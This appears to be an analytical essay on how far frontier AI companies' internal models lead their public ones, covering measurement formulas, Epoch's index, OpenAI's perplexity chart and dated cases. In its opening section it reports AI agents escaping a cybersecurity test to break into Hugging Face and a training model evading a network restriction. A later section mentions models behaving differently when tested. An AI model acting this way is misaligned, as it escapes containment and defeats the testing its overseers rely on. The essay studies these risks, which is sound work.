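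This reply weakens the argument from caution, at least in its simple form, because the argument assumes that a dangerous model is less dangerous inside the company. Events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt that assumption. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible. Then on 20 September, an internal research model meant to work offline got round a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. The model in the September incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

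How much safer it is to keep a model internal depends on the danger. It helps a lot against criminals who would use the model to attack hospitals, because far fewer people have access to it. If the model might ignore its instructions, keeping it internal helps only as much as the company's own controls do. If executives might misuse it, keeping it internal shuts out people who might have noticed the misuse or competed with them.

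A company's claim of caution is therefore more convincing if it also restricts its own use of the model. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and later resumed training without giving them internet access. These steps held back the company's internal work as well as its outside business. If a company refused to sell a model because it was too dangerous but let the same model run its research with few limits, it would protect the public from misuse by customers but not from the risks of its own use.

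Anthropic's reply also suggests that caution can narrow the gap. If a developer delays pretraining a stronger model, public models have time to catch up with the internal ones. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a related proposal from Pachocki. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate new models by the time anyone first uses them, including how to challenge the safety case, a developer's argument that its model is safe enough. He also proposes common limits on development that nobody would cross until people could monitor AI behaviour better. If developers kept to such limits, public models would also have time to catch up, because internal ones would improve more slowly.

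A company widens the gap if it holds back a model while training better ones, and lets the gap close if it stops training. It may do either out of concern for safety.

### What each argument predicts

If competition limits the gap, the lag between internal and public models should stay at a few months or shrink. When one leading developer releases a much better model, others that have something comparable should follow quickly. If several leading developers held back comparable models for a year or more while earning money from weaker ones, that would be strong evidence against the argument. A single developer far ahead of the rest would be a different case, because it would have no close competitor pushing it to release.

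If caution explains the gap, each delay should begin when a model fails a test that the company can describe and end with a fix that it can demonstrate. The gap should be widest for abilities such as cyberattack, where misuse could do the most harm, and smaller for harmless work such as making spreadsheets. The company should also be restricting its own staff's use. This explanation would be hard to defend if a developer held back a model that had passed all its tests, or let employees use without restriction one that it called too dangerous to sell. If the pessimists among Mills's sources are right that no adequate fix exists, the gap should keep growing until either the companies stop training or their executives release the models anyway.

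These predictions differ most clearly when a rival releases a better model while a developer's equivalent is still failing safety tests, because competition would push the developer to release and caution would make it wait. GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle the question, since OpenAI changed the model before it released the next version. To test the predictions on future cases, outsiders would need to know when a model failed, what the developer changed, who used the model inside the company in the meantime, and when it went on sale.

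## How the gap can be measured

Dates of release and internal use do not show how far apart internal and public models are. For that, someone has to score the best internal model and the best public model on the same scale and on the same day. Suppose they can. Let I(t) be the best internal score on day t, and P(t) the best public score on that day. Three quantities follow:

- The capability gap is I(t) − P(t).
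- The time lag is t − s, where s is the first day on which the best internal score reached P(t).
- The catch-up time is u − t, where u is the first day on which the best public score reaches I(t).

If the best model in existence is already on sale, the first formula can give a negative number, and it is simplest to call the gap zero. People who worry about exclusive access would most like to know the catch-up time, because it is how long only insiders will have an ability. But they can't calculate it until u has passed.

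### How the numbers move

Suppose a developer keeps every model internal for four months before selling it. Its first model scores 145 on some index, is ready on 1 September and goes on sale on 1 January. The second scores 150, is ready on 1 January and goes on sale on 1 May. The third scores 156, is ready on 1 April and goes on sale on 1 August.

| Date | Best internal score | Best public score | Capability gap | Time lag |
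|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 150 | 145 | 5 points | 7 months |
| 1 April | 156 | 145 | 11 points | 7 months |
| 30 April | 156 | 145 | 11 points | 8 months |
| 1 May | 156 | 150 | 6 points | 4 months |

Although the developer's policy has not changed, the gap more than doubles on 1 April, when a better internal model arrives, and the lag halves on 1 May, when a better public model is released. On 30 April the lag is eight months, even though no model has been kept internal for more than four, because the best public model keeps getting older until the next one replaces it. A figure for a single day therefore depends heavily on where that day falls between releases, so an average over several months is more informative.

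On 1 August the lag is four months again, which is also the catch-up time from 1 April, when the third model was new. The catch-up time from one date becomes the lag on a later date, so the current lag is a rough guide to how long insiders will keep their present lead, as long as companies don't change their habits.

When the pace of progress changes, the lag or the gap can also change while the other stays the same. If the best internal score rises steadily by r points a year and the lag is L years, the gap is r × L points. At 15 points a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of 5 points. If progress doubles to 30 points a year and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 10 points, so a company can double its advantage without changing its release timetable. If the gap instead stays at 5 points, the lag falls to two months, and someone who watched only the lag would think that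 the public was catching up.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores about 158. Forethought worries about a scenario in which a company makes three years of progress in four months. In that case, a public model four months behind the company's internal one would trail it by three years of progress at the old rate of 15 points a year, or 45 points. That is more than the roughly 32 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5.

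### Epoch's method for open-weight models

Outsiders cannot plot I(t), but they can measure a similar gap. Epoch AI has calculated how far the best open-weight models trail the best models of any kind scored on its index. The leaders are mostly models that companies sell without publishing the weights. Both groups count as public models here, so the result is not the gap between internal and public models, but the same method is the obvious one to use for measuring it.

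The index is based on the assumption that a model's benchmark score depends on the difference between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D: score = σ(a × (C − D)). Here a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives the values of C, D and a. C has no natural zero or unit, so the index's builders choose a convenient scale for it.

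Epoch AI measured how many days open-weight models lagged behind the leading models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then averaged the results. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days since that date.

"Not significantly better" needs a definition because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times, so that some results could appear more than once and others not at all, and refitted the index each time. If the open-weight model beat an earlier leader in at least 5% of these reruns, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up with that leader.

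Comparing two models within the same rerun matters because part of the uncertainty in their scores is about the scale itself and pushes both scores in the same direction. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, with a plausible range from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, with a range from 155.4 to 165.8. Although the ranges overlap, GPT-5.5 could still be ahead in nearly every rerun.

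By this method, open-weight models lagged by four months on average. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three months. The lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher than the earlier leader's. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

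The four-month and 8-point figures treat noise differently. The four-month figure ignores any difference that could be noise, while the 8 points are a plain difference between scores. A gap of 8 points built up over four months would imply progress of 24 points a year. Over six months, the stricter figure, it would imply 16, much closer to the 15 in the example above. The six-month figure is therefore the better match for the gap in points, and anyone who quotes "four months" should also say which rule produced it.

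### Applying the method to internal models

Applying the method to internal models would mean replacing the open-weight models with public ones and the leaders with internal ones. The arithmetic would stay the same, but some of the inputs would be hard to get.

The most obvious problem is that Epoch AI's index includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and an internal model normally has none. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a May 2026 system marked as unreleased, without an index score. Developers would have to run the usual benchmarks on their internal models and publish the results, or let someone else do so.

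Dates would also become uncertain, because an internal model has no release date that everyone can look up.

The 5% rule would work badly if developers published little. With fewer results, the reruns differ more from one another, so the public model beats the internal one by luck more often and is more likely to count as caught up. A developer that ran three benchmarks on its internal model would appear to have a smaller lead than if it had run thirty. For internal models, it would be safer to publish the best estimate and the range than to treat uncertainty as evidence that the gap is small.

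Measuring the time lag would require much less disclosure than measuring the capability gap. The lag is the time since an internal model first reached the level of today's best public model. If the developer of that public model discloses when it first had the model working, the lag is at least the time since that date. It is longer if another developer reached that level earlier without disclosing it. This requires only one date, for a model the public can already test. Calculating the capability gap requires a score for the company's best unreleased model.

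Epoch AI acknowledges that its figure probably understates how far open-weight models are behind, because leading companies do not always release their best models. If the best public model is four months behind the best internal one, and open-weight models are six months behind the best public one, people who rely on open-weight models are about ten months behind the insiders.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

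OpenAI has come closer to showing the gap directly. On 22 November 2026 it published the essay in which Pachocki proposed that developers use one measure, perplexity, to compare their models and set common safety limits. The accompanying chart shows models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as an internal model. The Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, noted that companies usually guard such data as trade secrets.

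Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a test text, the tester takes the natural logarithm of each probability, changes the sign and averages the results:

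log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or about 37%.

Pachocki calls a model a "compressor", because a program that predicts a text well needs less space to store it. He thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that the later stages bring them out. OpenAI has therefore tracked perplexity on text that the models did not see in training, and has linked its levels to what the models could do:

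| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | A model began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | OpenAI expects further new abilities, but does not know which |

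The probabilities are calculated from the scores. The scores come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, according to *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Private code is a sensible choice because other people's models are unlikely to have seen it, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

The curve did not fall steadily. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly better on this measure. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the curve dropped sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A footnote in the essay, which the Free Press Journal summarised in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, attributes the steep progress of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation,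 though OpenAI says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

The step from GPT-6.2 Astra to the internal model is a capability gap as defined above, with the sign reversed because lower is better, and it covers only one developer. The chart shows this gap more clearly than the lag because it places models by "release or evaluation date". If a public model is plotted at its release date, the curve leaves out the months it spent inside the company, and a reader cannot tell when OpenAI first reached that level.

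Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, soon announced that Microsoft had tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's code sample, with OpenAI's permission, and measured a log-perplexity of 0.819. He said this was close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, the version that has been through pretraining but not the later stages. Microsoft uses the same tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) as OpenAI, so Suleyman considered the two companies' numbers directly comparable. He called the access to OpenAI's test set a special case and expected that the industry would need other test sets.

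Microsoft's figure is evidence that two companies can compare themselves while publishing only a number. Measuring an industry-wide gap requires this kind of comparison, because I(t) is the best internal score at any company. If each developer compared its internal model only with its own products, nobody would know which internal model was ahead.

### Objections to perplexity

The best-known technical objection is that models of equal ability can have very different scores if their tokenisers divide text differently (O'Shei, 2026, *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*). Suppose a model's loss, summed over all the tokens in a 1,000-byte file, is 240. If its tokeniser cuts the file into 300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. An equally good model whose tokeniser uses longer tokens and needs only 250 scores 0.96. The second model looks worse by 0.16, which is more than the difference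 between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76.

Suleyman suggested solving this with bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by the file's length in bytes, instead of its number of tokens, and by ln 2 to convert it to bits. Both models in the example then score about 0.35. The score no longer depends on how many tokens the file contains, but different developers would still have to use the same file for their scores to be comparable.

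OpenAI changed tokenisers with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the new tokeniser cuts code into fewer tokens, the later models would look worse than they were, which would explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4. The change hardly affects the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model, provided that both use the same tokeniser.

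A second objection, more serious for measuring the gap, is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz thinks this leaves out at least half the picture. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart, yet GPT-5.2 is almost 28 points ahead on the ECI, because OpenAI had meanwhile taught its models to reason at length before answering. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2 internal and sold only GPT-4, its perplexity figures would have shown almost no gap. In a list of the measure's weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki says that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not reduce perplexity.

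OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about the growth of AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. Small samples are most troublesome when two models perform similarly, as an internal model and the public one before it often do. Publishing the number of tokens and a margin of error would largely settle the matter.

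OpenAI's sample also contains only code. *PALOMA* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on many kinds of text separately, because a good result on one kind may not carry over to others. A company that adds more code to its training data could improve its score on the sample without making its model any better at biology or persuasion. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as something developers adjust.

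Even with a perfectly fair perplexity score, outsiders can't tell which tasks a model can do. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces part of the difficulty to the way multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into marks. Because of this conversion, steady improvement in a model's predictions can cause sudden jumps in its test results. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a wrong one 45%. A better model gives them 40% and 42%, which is a large improvement, but it still picks the wrong answer and gets no mark. With slightly more training, it gives them 43% and 40% and gets the mark.

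O'Shei concludes that people who want limits on training should test whether models complete tasks, stay within their permissions and behave safely in isolated environments. Google DeepMind researchers have also said that low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. These are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, but weaker reasons not to publish it, since it can show that a company's next base model is well ahead of its last one before anyone has built tests to reveal what the new model can do. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, also thought perplexity was a better guide than the amount of computing power used in training, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

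Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation in place of the date. That chart would also help in assessing the concentration of power. If an internal model is better only because the company spent more on it, a rich competitor can catch up by spending as much. If it is better for the same spending, the company has a method that others lack, and money alone will not close the gap.

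### Which model, and which version of it

Any measure of the gap requires choosing which internal model to score, and several of a developer's snapshots could be considered its best on a given day. Log-perplexity can be measured as soon as pretraining ends, or even during it, but a fair result on tests of reasoning or programming has to wait for the later stages of training. The same model could therefore count as existing in January on one measure and in April on another. Pachocki concedes that new training methods can blur the line between the stages.

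The first day staff use a snapshot for real work might be the best date for this purpose, because insiders gain an advantage from using a model, not from storing it. A company could probably find that date in its own records. But this rule would miss a finished model that a company had deliberately set aside, and someone interested in what a company could do at short notice would want a date for that model too.

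A developer that scores all its snapshots and reports the highest result will slightly overstate its progress, because that result is usually partly due to luck. This matters when the gap is only a few points. Scoring the chosen snapshot again on new questions would remove most of this bias.

Specialised models are a bigger problem for a single overall score. A company might have an internal model that finds software flaws far better than any public one but is ordinary at everything else. An index of many benchmarks could then show almost no gap. A company could also have a wide gap in research mathematics without gaining power over anyone.

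Measuring a separate gap for each kind of ability would avoid this. The gap in cyber offence, for example, would be the best internal score on cyber tests minus the best public score on the same tests, even if different models scored best in other fields. These figures would be noisier, because each rests on fewer tests, but they would be closer to what Forethought worries about.

If the aim is to find out how far behind the public is, P(t) should come from the version the public gets, with its filters on. Astra's cyber scores under OpenAI's special access programme, for example, do not show what an ordinary subscriber can do with the model. A second score, for the model without filters, would show how much of the gap is due to safeguards.

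### Tools and computing budgets

Most modern tests of AI agents measure both the model and its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and try again after a mistake. A company may have an excellent internal scaffold and give outside testers a plain one. If an internal model in the company's best scaffold beats a public model in a poor one, the test doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model.

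Giving a model more computing power has a similar effect, as it did when OpenAI's o1 had more time for each mathematics problem. The ECI largely hides such differences. Epoch AI's table lists Claude Opus 4.6 in settings that range from no extended reasoning to the maximum, all with the same score of 155.3. A single score is reasonable for ranking products, but it is less helpful for measuring the gap when insiders can afford to run a model at its maximum all day and most customers cannot.

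Testers could measure how much better the internal model itself is by holding the scaffold and the cost per task constant. But this would leave out the advantage insiders get from their tools and budget. A more complete report would give two comparisons, one with the same tools and budget on both sides, and one between the internal system as staff use it and the best system a customer can buy. The second is harder to standardise, and companies could reasonably object that it reveals a lot about how they work.

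### Tests that become too easy

Once a public model answers 98% of the questions on a benchmark, an internal model cannot score much higher, however capable it is. The measured gap therefore shrinks as models improve, even if the real gap does not, so the benchmark can fail to warn of a large gap.

The S-shaped curve in the ECI compensates for this, but it also magnifies errors near the top of the scale. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 correct answers to 99 counts for about as much as going from 50 to 67, so one badly worded question can shift the estimate considerably. When both models have nearly perfect scores on most tests, the index provides little reliable information about the distance between them.

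New tests help, but their designers normally have only public models to try them on. A test that the best public model mostly fails may still be too easy for an internal model. If an internal model solves nearly all of it, the published gap is only a lower limit.

Pachocki observes that perplexity was useful from GPT-2 through GPT-4, whereas it would make little sense to give GPT-2 most modern tests, and GPT-4 had largely exhausted the older ones. But perplexity has a floor, because no model can predict every token of somebody else's code. Nobody knows how high this floor is. If it were 0.60, a drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, and so would a drop from 0.70 to 0.68. The smaller step might be just as important as the larger one, even though it would barely show on a chart.

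### Scores without a natural unit

The floor is part of a more general problem, which is that nobody knows what a point on any of these scales means in practice. A model that is 8 points ahead on the ECI is not eight times as far ahead as one that leads by 1 point, at least not in any sense that matters to a person being hacked or outvoted. The distances depend on the S-shaped curve used for every benchmark in the index. A different curve could fit the results about as well and make some gaps wider and others narrower. OpenAI's scale has the same problem, since Pachocki emphasises that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

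The time lag largely avoids this problem. Measuring it only requires knowing which of two models is better and when the better one existed. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another would not change the order of the models or the dates on which the leaders overtook one another. The lag is therefore more reliable for comparing years, although it does not measure how much progress developers made in that time.

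The gap is better expressed as a difference between well-known models than in points. Epoch AI says the gap is about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which gives people who have used both some idea of its size. Suleyman likewise compared MAI-2 Base with GPT-5.6 Sol. This method fails if the gap is larger than any past difference between two public models, because then there is nothing familiar to compare it with.

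### Self-reporting and gaming

All the figures for internal models come from companies with an interest in the result. A company raising money may want its internal model to look far ahead, while one that fears regulation may want it to look ordinary. Common limits based on perplexity, of the kind Pachocki proposes, would give companies more reason to make their models look ordinary.

A developer could make the gap look smaller without publishing a false number. It could score an early snapshot, use a weak scaffold or stop the tests before the model had enough time. It could change its tokeniser, if the measure allowed that, or leave some code out of the training data if the test consisted of code. It could also tune its public model to do well on widely watched benchmarks, which would raise P(t) more than the model's real usefulness. Epoch AI raises a similar worry about open-weight models,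 which tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones.

A model that behaves differently in tests could also score lower than it would in use, and OpenAI expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested. A base model's log-perplexity might be somewhat harder to manipulate in this way, because the tester reads the probabilities directly instead of relying on the model's effort. But later stages of training could add abilities that log-perplexity doesn't measure.

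Outside testers are the usual remedy for self-reporting, and some now have the kind of access they would need. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the four organisations can use model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on the evaluation. Their first task is to examine alignment and safeguards, not to measure the capability gap. But a tester who can load a checkpoint and read the evaluation data could also check a log-perplexity score and see whether the company had chosen its best checkpoint or a convenient one.

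## How large the gap has been

Nobody outside the companies has scored the best internal and public models side by side over several years, so outsiders have to estimate the gap from dates and a few striking results. Two models have reasonably firm dates for the start and end of the gap. The public waited about seven months for one and three to four months for the other. For most other models, only a minimum gap is known, and some were still internal in late November 2026.

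### Dates for eight models

GPT-4 is the earliest model with good dates. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, quoted by the blogger miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to test the model. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by then and released it in March 2023.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points, a gold-medal score, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. According to the blog post *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI had not released the model, which was not the upcoming GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in early August. Three weeks later Acharya and Delaney wrote that the olympiad model would not be released for months, so OpenAI's newest product was probably not its best model for mathematics.

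OpenAI tried another internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians compiled as a challenge for AI. It published the attempts on 14 February 2026 and explained in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the model was still in training at the time.

GPT-6 Astra also produced results before it went on sale. By 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had credited an internal version of Astra with solving problems that had been open for at least a decade. OpenAI published its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, on 3 September.

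By then OpenAI already had a stronger model. *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*, an article from the Mexican news outlet N+, reports that OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and described it as more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set the model to work on 1 September on all the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A week later, OpenAI's own *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can break down in finite time, which would settle one of them. The same model produced the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that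 it was working to release the model, but Mills still called it unreleased on 24 November.

Anthropic reported on 10 August 2026, in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had developed with Claude. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline of the work ends on 16 November.

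| Model | First known internal availability | Restricted release | Public release | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | Outside testers only | March 2023 | System card, quoted by miclchen |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | None known | Not before 28 August 2025; later history unknown | OpenAI; Acharya and Delaney |
| OpenAI's First Proof model | By 14 February 2026 | None known | Unknown | OpenAI |
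| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | Anthropic's system card; Amodei's later post for June |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | In the days after 3 September 2026 | OpenAI; OpenAI |
| Claude version behind the August result | By 10 August 2026 | None known | Unknown | Anthropic |
| OpenAI model behind the manuscripts | By 1 September 2026 | None known | Still internal on 24 November 2026 | OpenAI, quoted by Willison; Mills |
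| Claude version behind the Riemann proof | By 16 November 2026 | None known | Still internal on 24 November 2026 | Alpöge, summarised by Mowshowitz; Mills |

Astra's dates give a delay of at least 33 days. The actual delay must have been longer, because before 1 August OpenAI's staff had already turned the model's arguments into manuscripts, and the model had translated each one into a form that a computer could check. In May, OpenAI had announced that "an unreleased model" had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI did not say that this model was an early Astra, but if it was, the delay was more than three months.

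The model behind the manuscripts had been internal for at least twelve weeks by the time of Mills's report. During those weeks OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra but kept this older and possibly stronger model internal. A new release doesn't necessarily close the gap, even for a day. When the first customers got Astra on 3 September, its successor had already been working on the Millennium problems for two days.

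### Which models leave no dates

System cards usually give the most exact dates, but companies publish them for models they have released or intend to release, so a model that never leaves the company may not have one. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public only because the company had already planned to launch it.

Announcements of results have the opposite bias, because they cover unreleased models but only the successful ones. The company also decides when to publish. Anthropic had good reason to look advanced around its stock-market debut. Its August post came in the months before the debut, and Alpöge's proof came the same week. A company with an equally strong model that didn't want attention would not appear in the table.

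Google, Meta and xAI are missing from it, but they have internal models too. Acharya and Delaney mention Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on its own private data and kept for its engineers. They also describe a leak in July 2025, when an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Most of these may have been old versions and minor variants, so the leak doesn't show that any of them was better than what xAI was selling.

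Outsiders also learn about unreleased models through accidents. Unreleased OpenAI models drew attention because they broke into Hugging Face's systems. If they had stayed within their test environment, outsiders might have learned nothing about them.

### Mathematics results as evidence of a gap

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, because people can check a proof without using the model that produced it. The strongest models also score too close to the maximum on the usual math tests for those tests to distinguish them. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems. Unsolved problems can still show that one model is better than another.

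A list of solved problems is a poor measure of the gap without a count of the problems the model failed to solve. Willison (2026) raised this about the ten August results, which OpenAI published without a count of failures. OpenAI disclosed more in October. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts covered 372 families of results. If each family answered one problem, the model solved about one in eleven. Measuring the gap would require giving the best public model the same problems and the same computing budget.

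OpenAI estimated that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can subscribe to. A subscriber therefore had access to enough computing for a typical result and lacked only the model. But the average may leave out failed attempts, in which case the true figure would be much higher.

Some of the results were also wrong at first. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. This is why Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* gives a count of 722 manuscripts and Techno-Science gives 719. At that point about 42% of the main results had a version that a computer could check. OpenAI had also given up a First Proof solution that it first thought was probably correct, and admitted that it had sometimes picked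 the best of several attempts by hand.

The Navier–Stokes proof comes closest to a direct comparison, because two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, were working on related problems with public models. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, after almost a year of work. According to Willison, they relied heavily on Claude and on OpenAI's Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's internal model took about 88 hours.

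Comparing four days with a year isn't a fair measure of the gap. OpenAI started after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and it helps to know that a problem can be solved. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer. N+ reports that OpenAI denied having seen their work before publication but did not rule out that anonymised user data had helped improve its models. It is also unclear which versions of Claude the two men used, since Alpöge could have had access to internal ones.

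### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In August, Anthropic's research version of Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. Fourteen weeks later, Alpöge had a full proof by a different method.

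Computers have verified this proof. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and it ran to 17 million lines. On 21 November the developers and users of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had to rule out several ways in which such a proof can mislead:

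- The code might state the wrong theorem, but experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
- The code might not run for anyone else, but dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- The checking program might have a flaw, so they used several, written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument.
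- The code might contain something malicious that interferes with the checks, so they ran the checks on an exported copy that could not execute anything.

On 25 November, Alpöge's colleagues published a version of only about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking it a day later, and the software found no errors. Mathematicians still have to understand the argument. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its prize.

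These checks show that the mathematics is right, but not which version of Claude Alpöge used or how much of the work was his own. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted at the time that his announcement did not name the version. Later press reports said it was unreleased, which is plausible because Anthropic had said an unreleased version was used for the August result. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work towards a promising approach before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. An expert with a public model might have got part of the way, but nobody can now test this cleanly, because newer models may have learned from the published proof.

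Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI published on 6 October. If that result helped him, one company's unreleased model contributed to a breakthrough at another, and anyone else could have read the same manuscript. Publishing a model's results can therefore spread some of its benefits without giving anyone access to the model.

Outsiders badly underestimated what internal models could do. Forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035 until the week before the announcement, although Mowshowitz notes that many of them do not update their estimates often. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" only 35 days before the announcement. These errors suggest that public models are a poor guide to internal ones, but they could also mean that even well-informed people underestimate AI in general. Anthropic's doubts in August suggest that both explanations are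 partly true.

### How long outside testers had access

Developers sometimes disclose when they gave a new model to outside testers. The model already existed by then, so the time from that date to its release is a lower bound on how long it was internal. miclchen collected these dates from system cards and testers' reports, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and then checking some entries by hand, so individual dates could be wrong. The table lists the models for which outsiders can calculate the delay to the day or almost to the day.

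| Model | First documented outside access | Release | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 2½ months |
| o1-mini | 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 15 days |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
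| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 days |

Testers usually spent less time on a model than the gap lasted. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days, starting three weeks before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much longer to develop its experiments.

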